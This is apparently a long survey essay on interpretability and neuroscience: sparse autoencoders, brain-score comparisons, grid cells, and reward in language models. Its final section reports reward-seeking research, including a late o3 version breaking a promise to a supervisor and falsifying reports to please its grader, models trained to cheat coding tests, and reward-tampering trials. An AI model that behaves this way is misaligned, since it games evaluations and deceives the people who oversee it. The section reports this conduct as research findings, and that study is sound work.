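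The attendee at Olah's COSYNE talk thought neuroscientists would recognise the Jennifer Aniston cell in this feature. Each responds to one famous thing, in both pictures and words. But the feature is a direction across many units. Templeton and colleagues compared a random sample of features from their smallest dictionary with every feedforward unit in the earlier layers. For 82% of the features, no unit had a correlation above 0.3. Recording from single units, as Quian Quiroga's group did, would probably have missed those features.

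The name of a feature may describe only its strongest activations. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique posted soon after the paper, objects that most of the time when the "Golden Gate Bridge feature" is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues reported that the feature also responds, more weakly, to other bridges and monuments. They argued that the strongest activations matter most because they have the greatest effect on the model, and that very weak ones may mean little. This reasonably defends using the name to explain what the model does when the feature is strongly active, but not using the feature as an alarm, since weak activations could set it off on unrelated text.

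A feature for errors in computer code is better evidence that features contribute to the model's computation. It was active on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in three programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in English directions to turn right. It was also active on division by zero and other mistakes. When the researchers held the feature at a high value, the model produced an error message for a correct program that added 1 and 2. When they held it at a strongly negative value, the model answered 3 for a program with the misspelling, as if the program were correct. Both values were outside the feature's normal range, which never goes below zero on real text, so these experiments don't measure how much the feature matters in ordinary use.

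The dictionaries also left up to 35% of the variation in the activations unexplained. Many features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. These "dead" features made up 2% of the smallest dictionary and 65% of the largest, so the largest had only about 12 million working features.

### Dictionaries that disagree

Some features split into several when the dictionary is made larger. If a model had one true set of features, a larger dictionary should only add the missing ones. Bricken and colleagues found that one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, became three in a larger dictionary. One of the three responded specifically to data that encoded ordinary text. They also found hundreds of features for the word "the", including one for "the" in physics text and another for "the" in mathematics text.

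Splitting could be an artefact of the penalty. If "the" and physics each had a feature with a strength of 1, the total penalty would be 2λ, while a single feature for their combination could have a smaller penalty. But Bricken and colleagues suspected that the model did represent some combinations as single items, because treating "the" in a physics text as one item can predict the next word more sharply than adding separate predictions for "the" and for physics. This resembles Rigotti's argument that a combination can be useful in itself.

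In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Patrick Leask and colleagues tested whether larger dictionaries approach a final set of features. They moved features between dictionaries of different sizes and found that some features in the larger dictionary captured information the smaller one had missed, while others were versions of features already in the smaller one. They then trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions in the first one's dictionary. A feature for Einstein, for example, broke down into features including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They concluded that making dictionaries larger is unlikely to produce one set of units that suits every purpose, and that the choice of size is subjective.

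Dictionaries of the same size can also contain different features. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same activations of a Llama model, changing only the random starting weights. In dictionaries of about 131,000 features, only 30% of the features were shared. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gerasimov and others, which found that individual features were unstable but the subspaces they occupied (the sets of activations that groups of features could produce together) were reproducible.

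Two dictionaries can share no directions and still cover the same plane. For example, one might use the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the other (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). Retraining could therefore break an explanation that depends on a particular direction, but not one that depends only on the plane.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

Researchers could accept an arbitrary dictionary if it helped them do something useful. In March 2025 Lewis Smith, Neel Nanda and others at Google DeepMind reported disappointing results from a test of whether sparse autoencoders could help detect prompts in which the user had harmful intentions. A simple probe on the model's raw activations worked almost perfectly, including on kinds of prompts absent from its training data. Probes limited to a few features from a sparse autoencoder did worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder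 on conversations closed about half the gap, but the simple probe still did better. The team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority, and some months later Nanda described its wider turn towards methods it could test on practical tasks.

The probe had two advantages. It was trained on labelled examples of the property being tested, whereas the autoencoder's dictionary was learned without information about which property that would be. The probe could also use all the information in the activations, including whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. The result is therefore strong evidence against using sparse autoencoders to detect properties researchers can already define and label, but weaker evidence against using them to look for properties nobody has thought of.

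*Position* (2025) bases its case for sparse autoencoders on this distinction, recommending them for discovering unknown concepts rather than acting on known ones. A researcher must suspect that a model represents code errors before training a probe for them, but a dictionary may contain such a feature even if no one was looking for it. The researcher still has to test the feature by other means, since it can look plausible without being used by the model.

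Sparse autoencoders remained in use in 2026. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes them as a scalable way to break activations into interpretable features. Other researchers have traced how features in one layer affect those in the next, treating the features as parts of a circuit. But Hu and colleagues warn that these features are not the only way to decompose a model's activity. By late 2026, researchers had good reason to treat a dictionary of features as a source of hypotheses rather than an inventory of the model's concepts.

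### Why the method travelled

Neuroscience's influence on sparse autoencoders is well documented. Cunningham and colleagues cite Olshausen and Field's 1997 paper when they state the problem they set out to solve. In its summary of *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic credits earlier efforts in "neuroscience, machine learning, and statistics". In his 2025 doctoral thesis, *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, Trenton Bricken writes that the method "builds directly" on sparse coding research into how the brain represents images. Bricken worked with Olshausen at Berkeley, and his supervisor, Kreiman, had helped discover concept cells.

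Bricken's thesis is less reliable about other people's inventions than about sparse autoencoders. It repeats the claims that random neural activity inspired dropout and that human attention inspired the transformer's attention mechanism, but the original papers support neither. Bricken has first-hand knowledge of the work on sparse autoencoders, and the citations support his account.

Sparse coding also reached language models by other routes. Bricken and colleagues describe earlier studies that applied sparse coding and related methods to word vectors, and they credit Lee Sharkey and colleagues with concentrating on sparse autoencoders before they did. The penalty also has several origins. In 1996, the year of Olshausen and Field's first paper, Robert Tibshirani introduced the lasso, a statistical method that uses the same absolute-value penalty to select a few useful variables. Neuroscience's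 particular contribution was to combine such a penalty with learning the dictionary, and to show that the result could be meaningful.

Interpretability research borrowed the mathematics of sparse coding, not the finding about simple cells. If recordings had shown that simple cells respond to spots instead of edges, Olshausen and Field's theory of the cortex would have failed. But their program would still have learned edges from the same photographs, and the same formula would still separate features in a language model. The method only requires data in which each example can be described with a few components. Olshausen and Field had tested it on artificial images made of scattered pixels or overlapping stripes, and it recovered those components.

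A shared origin therefore does little to explain why the method works on language models. Claude's activations come from a transformer trained by backpropagation, and neither transformers nor backpropagation came from research on the visual cortex. Researchers also tried to carry over more of the theory by making a model's own units into a sparse code, but this failed. Sparse activity saves a brain energy, but an ordinary language model does the same multiplications whether a unit's activation is large or zero.

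Bricken argues that brains and AI converged on similar solutions, as birds and aeroplanes did, rather than that one descends from the other. If brains and models both have to represent more things than they have neurons or units, both may use superposition, which neuroscientists have discussed as population coding. He expects sparse autoencoders to work on brain recordings and writes that collaborations to try this are under way. Those studies would treat the neurons' activity as the mixture to be separated, whereas the 1996 theory treated it as the sparse code.

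## Whether findings about brains hold in artificial networks

Researchers have applied sparse coding to language models as a method. They have also tested whether findings about brains hold in artificial networks, most thoroughly in vision, where networks and animals perform similar tasks.

### Shared visual detectors

The edge-detecting simple cells that Hubel and Wiesel found in cats have a clear counterpart in artificial networks. AlexNet's first layer had 96 filters, each 11 pixels square, which started with random weights. After training, many had become striped patterns with a particular angle and width, much like the receptive fields of simple cells. Others responded to patches of colour. The designers had built in local filters but no preference for edges, yet someone who knew only Hubel and Wiesel's recordings could have predicted much of what this layer learned.

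The photographs are the most likely reason for the match, since Olshausen and Field's program also learned edges, even though it had no labels. If several learning methods produce the same result from the same kind of data, that result probably doesn't depend on the details of training.

With high-low frequency detectors, the artificial network came first. Spatial frequency measures how quickly brightness changes across an image, so fur in sharp focus has a high frequency and a blurred background has a low one. Olah noticed units in InceptionV1 that respond to a high frequency on one side and a low frequency on the other. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes 15 of them, all in one layer about a third of the way through the network. They draw on two groups of earlier units, one for fine patterns and one for coarse patterns. In simplified form,

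detector = max(0, fine on left − fine on right + coarse on right − coarse on left)

The sum is 1 − 0 + 1 − 0 = 2 with fur on the left and blur on the right, and 1 − 1 + 0 − 0 = 0 with fur on both sides. The detectors often respond where a sharp object meets a blurred background, but they also respond where the frequency changes within an object. Eight of the 20 units in the next layer that receive the strongest weights from these detectors help to detect boundaries. Three other image networks have similar detectors between 29% and 33% of the way through the network.

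Neuroscientists then reported something similar in mice in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026; preprint 2023). They showed awake mice 5,100 photographs while recording thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex, and trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's responses. Overnight, they used the network to create the image predicted to excite a given neuron most. They also created 20 other images, as different from one another as possible, that were each predicted to produce at least 85% of the maximum response. The next day they showed the images to the same mice. Across 500 neurons in eight mice, the varied images produced on average 75% of the response to the best image.

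The images showed that many neurons have a receptive field in two parts. One part responds to a fixed pattern, while the other responds to almost any patch of a certain texture. In 77% of neurons, the texture part responded best to a higher frequency than the fixed part did. Ding and colleagues confirmed the division with new images that combined a fixed part and a texture part. These produced 86% of the response to the varied images, while images made entirely of texture produced only 31%. The researchers also filled the outlines of birds and their backgrounds with stripes, and used the predictive network to find which image would excite each neuron most. For 99.1% of neurons, that image contained a boundary between bird and background, whereas most simulated simple and complex cells responded most to plain stripes.

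The resemblance to high-low frequency detectors is suggestive, but the researchers drew it in their discussion and did not measure it by running the same test on both systems. The mouse neurons also tolerate shifts in only one part of the receptive field, which the definition of the artificial detectors does not require. The abstract of *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (2025), a preprint of the article, suggested that "universal visual representations" govern biological and artificial systems, while the journal article says only that both may share the property. Monkeys and people may not have such cells at the same stage, since complex features seem to appear earlier in the visual pathway of mice than of primates, according to *On sources to variabilities of simple cells in the primary visual cortex* (2025).

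The fly's visual system resembles a convolutional network even more closely than the cat's cortex does. *Neuronal parts list and wiring diagram for a visual system* describes the fly's optic lobe as about as close to a literal convolutional network as biology could produce. The lobe's columns form a regular hexagonal lattice, and the neurons of each type act like a feature map. Exact weight sharing therefore describes the lobe fairly well, though it fits the cat's cortex poorly. But rearing flies in darkness changes their visual neurons very little, so flies apparently don't learn these connections from what they see.

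### How researchers score likeness to the brain

To compare whole networks with brains, researchers usually ask how well a network's activations predict recorded neural responses. They show the same images to an animal and to the network. For each neuron, they find the weights that best turn the activations of one layer, a₁, a₂ and so on, into the neuron's responses:

predicted response = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …

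Researchers then test the predictions on images they left out of the fitting. A neuron responds slightly differently each time it sees the same image, so no model can predict all of its variation. If 80% of a neuron's variation is repeatable and the model predicts 40% of the total, the model explains half of the explainable variation (40/80).

An early study, *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (Yamins, Hong and colleagues, 2014), compared thousands of small convolutional networks with recordings from 168 sites in monkeys' inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the last main stage of the pathway for recognising objects. The monkeys saw 5,760 images of animals, chairs, faces and other objects on unrelated backgrounds. Networks that categorised the objects better also predicted the recordings better. Among networks optimised for categorising,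 without any neural data, the correlation between categorisation accuracy and prediction of the recordings was 0.78.

A larger network, also optimised only to recognise objects, predicted 48.5% of the explainable variation, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. It also did better than a hypothetical model given every object's category and nothing else, so it had captured something about IT beyond the categories. James DiCarlo, the senior researcher, later set up Brain-Score with others, a public ranking of networks by how well they predict neural and behavioural data.

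These results suggested that building better image classifiers would be enough to produce better models of the brain. Later work has mostly counted against this.

### High scores from different networks

Because the weights are fitted, networks with very different units can predict a neuron equally well. Suppose a neuron's response is 2e + t, where e is the strength of an edge and t is the strength of a texture. One network has units for e and t, and another has units for e + t and e − t. The first predicts the neuron with weights of 2 and 1, and the second with weights of 1.5 and 0.5, since 1.5(e + t) + 0.5(e − t) = 2e + t. Both get a perfect score, but only the first has units that match the two features.

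A network that accurately predicts brain activity doesn't necessarily process images in the same order as the brain. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues compared how well nine architectures predicted brain scans of people looking at 62 objects. After training and fitting, all nine did well. In *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023) trained networks directly on scans of four early visual areas. A network with a separate branch for each area predicted the scans accurately without learning the hierarchy that people usually attribute to those areas.

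Untrained networks can also score well at predicting brain activity. In *Deep Neural Networks predict Hierarchical Spatio-temporal Cortical Dynamics* (2016), a network with random weights predicted activity in the primary visual cortex (V1) better than a trained one, but did worse in the inferior temporal cortex (IT). In 2025, Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner reported that some untrained convolutional networks rival trained ones as models of the visual cortex. If random weights are enough, a good score may reflect the architecture or simple properties of the images more than anything the network has learned.

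Part of untrained networks' advantage over trained ones in V1 now looks like an artefact. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (Leutenegger, 2026) re-examines one such result from Leutenegger's earlier work. Some voxels, the small blocks of tissue that a brain scanner measures, respond strongly to every picture. If researchers leave this common pattern in the data, the measured similarity between two pictures depends largely on how strongly each one drives the whole area, which in V1 depends on contrast. Removing the pattern cut the untrained network's advantage in similarity from 0.030 to 0.005. In a second dataset with eight people, none of 28 analyses favoured the untrained network with the dataset's standard normalisation. When Leutenegger fitted weights to predict the voxels' responses, the trained network did better in both datasets.

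So training does help after all, but that doesn't make the trained network a good model of V1. A simple description of each image by its brightness and local contrast predicted the voxel responses better than any of the networks did. Comparisons with such simple baselines are essential, because a network can score well for reasons unrelated to recognising objects.

### Better classifiers that predict the cortex less well

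Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, tested how well 135 networks predicted recordings of IT neurons from two monkeys. Networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet tended to predict the neurons less well. A small network with 74.3% accuracy predicted them as well as a much larger one with 84.9%. Each monkey had seen only 14 images, shown at many positions, but the researchers found the same trend in three other IT datasets on the Brain-Score website.

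An update, *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025), reports that better classifiers were also better models of IT until they reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet. The best of these explained about half of the variation. Above that accuracy, the relationship reversed. EVA-02, a 2023 network that classified images more accurately than people, predicted IT no better than a small network from 2019.

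The most likely explanation is that the newer networks rely on different parts of the image. Linsley and colleagues asked people to mark the regions that help them recognise an object, and compared these with the regions that most affected each network's decision. Above a certain accuracy, more accurate networks matched people less, often because they used backgrounds or watermarks. In the 2023 study, the researchers also trained six networks to rely on the regions people had marked. These networks predicted IT better than any of the others, which suggests that the mismatch came mainly from training rather than architecture.

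Older architectures can therefore still do well. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) mentions a version of AlexNet, the 2012 design, that ranks third of 450 models on a Brain-Score dataset for V2, the area after V1. Its developers trained it to resist adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes designed to fool a network. This kind of training made no difference in Linsley's 2023 tests on IT.

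### Images that a network treats as the same

Prediction scores test whether a network keeps the information that neurons carry, but they are less informative about what it discards. A layer that records only the sum of two pixels gives the same output for the images (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), though a person would see that the bright spot has moved.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, searched for such images in real networks. They started with random noise and adjusted it until the activations in one layer nearly matched those for a photograph. Later layers then receive nearly the same input, so the network gives both images the same label. If the network ignored only what people ignore, people should also give them the same label.

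People could usually recognise the images matched to early layers. For the last layers, their choices among 16 categories were close to chance, and many of the images looked like noise. This happened in all ten standard image networks, including the top two on a neural prediction benchmark at the time. It also happened in two speech networks, whose matched sounds people could not recognise as words. Neither training without labels nor training networks to rely more on shape and less on texture solved the problem, although a preference for texture is a well-known difference between networks and people. Training on adversarial examples made the images easier to recognise, but they were still much harder to recognise than photographs.

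Feather and colleagues generated images that produced the same activations in a network as natural images did. People often couldn't recognise the generated images, and other networks often couldn't either. Feather and colleagues concluded that each network is insensitive to some differences that both people and other networks detect. Interpretability researchers therefore can't assume that two images with the same activations look alike to people, even if the network predicts brain responses well.

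### Grid cells

Animals can track their position by adding up their own movements, which neuroscientists call path integration. Several kinds of brain cell seem to help. A place cell in the hippocampus usually fires in one part of a room. A grid cell, which Edvard and May-Britt Moser's group described in rats in 2005, fires at many points that form a regular triangular lattice across the floor.

In 2018 Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind and University College London trained a recurrent network to do path integration. It received the speed and turning of a simulated rat and had to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells and of cells that signal which way the head is facing. In one layer, 129 of 512 units developed grid-like firing. This pattern depended on regularisation such as dropout. An agent that used the network then learned to navigate virtual mazes and take shortcuts.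 *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks* (2018) also reported grid-like units in networks trained to track location.

This looked like strong evidence that grid cells are a natural solution to path integration. If they are, researchers should expect to find them in any network that navigates successfully. In 2022 Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete tested this by training more than 11,000 networks with different settings. Nearly 90% learned to track position, but only about 10% of those developed grid-like units.

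The shape of the simulated place cells mattered most. With a single smooth bump of activity for each place cell, grids did not appear. The designer had to surround the bump with a ring of inhibition, for example by subtracting a wider bump. Along one direction, the strength of each spatial frequency k in such a target is

exp(−k²/2) − exp(−2k²)

if the narrower bump has a width of 1, the wider one has a width of 2, and both have the same area. This is zero when k is zero and largest when k is about 0.96, which corresponds to a repeating pattern with a spacing of 2π/0.96, or about 6.5. A layer that has to compress these targets does best with patterns near that spacing. A single bump has no such peak, since its strongest frequency is zero. The designer's choice of target therefore largely determined whether a grid appeared and how far apart its points were.

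Ben Sorscher, Surya Ganguli and colleagues, who had worked out much of this theory in 2019, replied that it correctly predicts when grids will and won't appear, so networks without grids don't count against it. This defence is reasonable, but it implies that path integration alone isn't enough to produce grids. Schaeffer and colleagues also objected that the necessary targets don't match real place cells. Researchers have since obtained grids by adding other constraints. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023), for example, adjusts how the network's activity changes as the simulated animal moves.

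Even when a network develops grid-like units, it may not depend on them. In 2023 Vemund Schøyen and colleagues removed units from one such trained network and found that losing those with the clearest grids did little harm to path integration. Another group of units, whose firing looked more like parallel bands, was essential, so a researcher guided by the rat recordings would have concentrated on the wrong units.

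### Language-selective units

Neuroscientists locate the brain's language areas by scanning people while they read sentences and lists of made-up words, then comparing the responses. Evelina Fedorenko and others have used this test to find areas, mostly in the left hemisphere, that respond more strongly to the sentences. Damage to these areas can severely impair language while leaving much of a person's reasoning intact.

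Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues applied the same test to 18 language models in 2024. They compared each unit's activations on sentences and on lists of made-up words, then selected the units with the largest difference relative to its variability. Ablating the selected units, a small fraction of the total, badly damaged performance on language tests, while ablating the same number of random units did much less harm. The selected units also predicted activity in people's language areas better than random units did.

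A test from brain imaging therefore found units that matter to language models, but it's less clear that they are a counterpart of the brain's language areas. In 2024 Mingjie Sun and colleagues found that a few activations in language models are far larger than the rest, and that setting a handful of them to zero can ruin a model. A random set of units will rarely include these, so a stronger control would ablate units that are as active as the units the test selected but don't prefer sentences.

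AlKhamissi and colleagues also applied the tests that neuroscientists use to find brain areas for demanding reasoning and for thinking about other people's minds. In people, these areas are largely separate from the language areas. The researchers found specialised units in some models but not in others. These results give no reason to assume that a language model has the same divisions as the brain.

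### Predicting brain activity from language models

In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with brain recordings from people reading or listening. In one dataset, the best model predicted nearly all the explainable variation, and models better at predicting the next word tended to match the recordings better. Some researchers took this as evidence that the brain's language areas also predict upcoming words.

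Much of that high score may have come from how researchers divided the data. Responses to events close in time overlap in a scan, so neighbouring sentences in a passage tend to produce similar scans whatever they mean. If a random split puts one sentence in the training set and the next in the test set, a model can score well from their closeness alone. In 2024 Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues showed that a feature encoding only this closeness beat the language models. They also traced the surprisingly good scores of untrained language models to sentence length and a sentence's position in the passage. These simple features play the same part as brightness and contrast in the V1 study.

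Language models still predict some brain activity under stricter tests, but better models do not always predict it better. In 2025 AlKhamissi and colleagues tracked models of eight sizes through training. Brain scores rose mainly as the models learned the rules of language, and were less closely related to later gains in knowledge and reasoning. Once a model predicted words better than people do, further improvement was no longer associated with higher brain scores. This resembles the turning point in image networks, though the language models' scores stopped tracking performance rather than clearly falling.

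Language models can also predict activity outside the language areas. In Bernstein Network's *“Nature Machine Intelligence” Study* (2025), Adrien Doerig and colleagues gave a language model captions of photographs and used its activations to predict brain scans of people who had looked at the photographs. This could mean that the visual cortex represents scenes in a form close to language, or that captions and visual areas both contain information about which objects are present and how they relate. Also in 2025, a team at Meta won a competition to predict brain activity during films by combining activations from text, sound and video models. Combining models helps predict scans, but makes it harder to conclude that any one model works like a brain.

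### Whether large models converge

If all capable systems arrive at similar representations, explanations might carry over from one network to another, and perhaps from brains to networks. Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT proposed in 2024 that models' representations converge as the models grow more capable, even when some learn from text and others from images. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea that appearances are shadows of a single reality. They suggested that convergence occurs because harder tasks leave fewer good solutions, larger models can find solutions that smaller ones miss, and training favours simple solutions.

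Huh and colleagues tested the idea on about a thousand pictures with captions. For each picture, they listed the ten others that an image model represented most similarly, then did the same for its caption in a language model. The score is the fraction of neighbours that the two lists share. If three of the ten nearest captions belong to pictures on the other list, the score for that item is 0.3. Better language models had higher scores, but the highest average was about 0.16, which is far above the 0.01 expected by chance but still a long way from the maximum of 1. The researchers acknowledged that they didn't know whether this was strong agreement.

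The measure is also open to criticism. In 2026 Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić showed that making networks wider or deeper can raise their similarity scores even when the networks have no real relationship. They corrected for this by shuffling the items to find the score expected by chance. Most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of items disappeared, but items still had similar close neighbours across models. This supports the narrower claim that models may place a cat closer to a dog than to a car without having much else in common.

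In 2025, Zirui Chen and Michael Bonner compared image networks with people and found that each network shared some directions in its activations with other networks but had many of its own. The shared directions best matched brain scans. A network reduced to fewer than ten of these directions was almost as similar to the brain as the full network. This helps to reconcile the high brain scores with Feather's unrecognisable images, because a network can match the brain in a few shared directions and still differ from people in most of what it computes.

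### When brain findings have been a good guide

Findings about brains have held most reliably in artificial networks when the network receives input similar to the brain's and many ways of learning lead to the same result. Edge detectors meet both conditions. They appear in networks with different architectures and training methods, and researchers can confirm them by looking at the weights. Grid cells failed the second condition, because most networks that solved the task did so without them. Researchers can check whether a result depends on how a network learns by training many networks with varied settings, which is impossible with animals.

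Overall brain scores have been a poor guide to how a network works. Image networks with similar scores can differ in their internal organisation and in what they ignore, and scores can rise because of contrast, sentence length or the timing of a scan. For language models, the most useful idea from neuroscience so far has been comparing responses to sentences and made-up words, which gave researchers a specific set of units to ablate. The brain's wider division into language, reasoning and social areas has not reliably shown researchers where to look.

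## Whether the neuroscience of motivation applies to language models

A language model's tasks are very different from a hungry animal's, but developers train language models with rewards, and the models learn from text written by people who feel hunger, fear and ambition.

In functional terms, a motivational state is an internal state that selects a goal and sustains its pursuit. Hunger, for example, makes a rat run, swim or press a lever to reach food, and it fades once the rat has eaten. This definition leaves aside what motivation feels like.

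### Drives, wanting and liking

In mice, a group of cells in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, helps produce hunger. In 2011 Yexica Aponte and colleagues used light to activate these cells in well-fed mice, which began to eat heavily within minutes. Recordings in 2015 showed that the same cells become less active within seconds when a hungry mouse discovers food, before it eats. Hunger therefore depends on what the animal expects as well as on its energy reserves.

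A drive can also determine how rewarding an outcome is. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed in 2014 that reward measures how far an outcome moves the body towards its ideal state. In the simplest case,

reward = |target − level before| − |target − level after|

Suppose the target is 10 and a meal adds 5. At a level of 4, the meal reduces the gap from 6 to 1, so the reward is 5. At a level of 9, the meal widens the gap from 1 to 4, so the reward is −3.

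The neuroscientist Kent Berridge showed that pursuing something and enjoying it depend on different brain mechanisms. In 1989 he and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine in rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding. But when the experimenters put sugar water in their mouths, the rats still licked their lips, as healthy rats do. In a 2003 study, mice with extra dopamine ran more eagerly towards a sweet reward than normal mice did, but showed no greater signs of enjoying it. Berridge calls the two processes "wanting" and "liking". He and Terry Robinson used the distinction to explain why people with addictions may crave a drug more and more while enjoying it less.

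Wanting can also change without any new experience of the reward. In 2013 Mike Robinson and Berridge trained rats to expect a squirt of unpleasantly salty water whenever a lever appeared, and the rats came to turn away from the lever. The researchers then gave the rats injections that depleted their bodies of salt, a state the rats had never been in before. When the lever next appeared, the rats rushed over and nibbled it, though they had not yet tasted salt in their new state. They had learned a negative value for the lever, so the change in their bodies must have changed its value to them.

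A language model might acquire something similar through training by reward, by learning from human writing, or because engineers deliberately built it in.

### Reward during training

Developers usually apply rewards to a language model with a policy-gradient method. For each weight,

change = η × (reward − expected reward) × slope of the log probability of the answer

Suppose a model chooses between answers A and B, and a single weight, z, sets the probability of A to 1/(1 + e^−z). If that probability is 0.2, z is −1.39, and the slope of A's log-probability with respect to z is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The model answers A and receives a reward of 1, while the expected reward was 0.2. If the learning rate η is 1, z rises by (1 − 0.2) × 0.8 = 0.64, and the probability of A rises from 0.2 to 0.32.

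The difference between actual and expected reward resembles the prediction error that dopamine neurons signal. But dopamine also affects what an animal does now, as the starving rats show. A language model's reward is a number that the training software uses to update the weights after the model has answered. No unit in the model receives it as an input, and the software stops computing it when training ends, whereas an animal's dopamine system works throughout its life.

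Backpropagation calculates a separate correction for every weight, while dopamine neurons send broadly similar signals to many cells, which combine them with local activity. Zador and colleagues point out that chemicals other than dopamine also adjust learning in the brain. Noradrenaline, for instance, signals arousal and novelty, and shifts an animal between using familiar strategies and exploring new ones.

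Even if reward shapes a model's behaviour, it need not become the model's goal. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued this in 2022 with the example of a robot that gets a reward for putting trash in a bin. When the reward arrives, the computations running in the robot's network are mostly about trash and bins, so the update strengthens those. Suppose the robot later learns that pressing a button also delivers the reward. Pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of clearing trash, so a robot whose goal is clean floors has a reason not to press it.

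Turner disputed the common reply that training should produce systems that seek reward because it selects for high reward. Turner argued that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, a network that heads for red objects will score as well as one that seeks reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people do not make that their main aim.

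Turner limited his argument to policy-gradient methods without explicit planning. *When is reward ever the optimization target* describes an objection from the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who argues that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The objection is strongest for systems that predict the rewards of several plans and choose the best. People also plan, at least for important decisions, so the systems Turner excluded include some of the most capable ones.

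Turner later found a weakness in his argument, which assumed that a system would form other goals before it knew anything about reward. A language model has already learned about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen reasoning about them from the start. He now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training will not produce a system that mainly pursues the reward signal for its own sake.

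### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

Psychologists had to solve a similar problem with animals, since a rat that presses a lever for food may want the food or may press out of habit. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then paired the pellets with a drug that caused nausea. When these rats returned to the lever, which now delivered nothing, they pressed it less than rats that had not learned to avoid the pellets. Their pressing therefore depended on what they expected to get.

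*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied comparable logic to language models. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what is rewarded by its grader, the process that scores its answers. A model that seeks reward and one that follows the developers' intentions behave identically when the grader rewards what the developers intend, so the researchers made the grader's rewards conflict with those intentions.

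The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. They did this rather than state the grader's wishes in the prompt because a model might disbelieve the statement or realise it was being tested. The first copy's documents described a grader that favours one style of Python code and users who favour another. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. None of the documents showed a model acting on anyone's preferences, so the copies could not learn to do so by imitation.

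Describing only the grader's preference would have been ambiguous because a model might infer that users shared it. The researchers saw such inferences in early experiments. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style and concluded that the leadership must want it too.

The score compares how often the two copies use a given style:

gap = log-odds when the grader favours it − log-odds when the other party favours it

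The log-odds of a rate p are ln(p/(1 − p)). If the rates are 70% and 30%, the gap is 0.85 − (−0.85) = 1.7 in the grader's favour. To check the method, the researchers trained three models to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The gaps identified the right party in most tests, but the gap for the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of the four evaluations.

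Højmark and colleagues then tested four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership and European law. There was little or no trend in conflicts that did not involve the grader. On two of the four main evaluations, however, the increase was small or uncertain.

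The most striking results concerned honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then either break the promise or fail at its task. Some documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and a leadership that valued honesty, while others described a grader that rewarded honesty and a leadership that valued finishing the task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
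|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In one transcript, the late version recalled that the leadership treated broken commitments as serious failures, reasoned that the grader would run unit tests, and broke its promise. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

Further evidence came from two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. On short Python tasks, this training raised the average gap in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

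This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's choices depend more on what it predicts its grader will favor. But the evidence from o3 comes from a single training run, and training on the documents may have changed the models in other ways. The definition also covers a model that pleases its grader in order to achieve something else, such as avoiding modification. The results therefore weaken Turner's position without refuting it. Following a grader's preferences about code is also different from taking control of the reward signal. In a 2024 Anthropic experiment, models tampered with their own reward in well under 1% of trials, even after training on tasks that encouraged cheating.

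Some evidence comes from inside models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that probes on Claude Fable 5 could distinguish the training tasks that were easier to cheat on, and that this distinction grew over training. Steering against the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward.

### Units that track value and surprise

Researchers have also found signals in language models that resemble those of dopamine neurons. In a 2025 paper, Can Demircan and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B simple decision problems in which the prompt listed past choices and rewards. Using sparse autoencoders, they found features that closely matched temporal-difference errors. The model had learned these features only by predicting text, and interfering with them disrupted its estimates of value.

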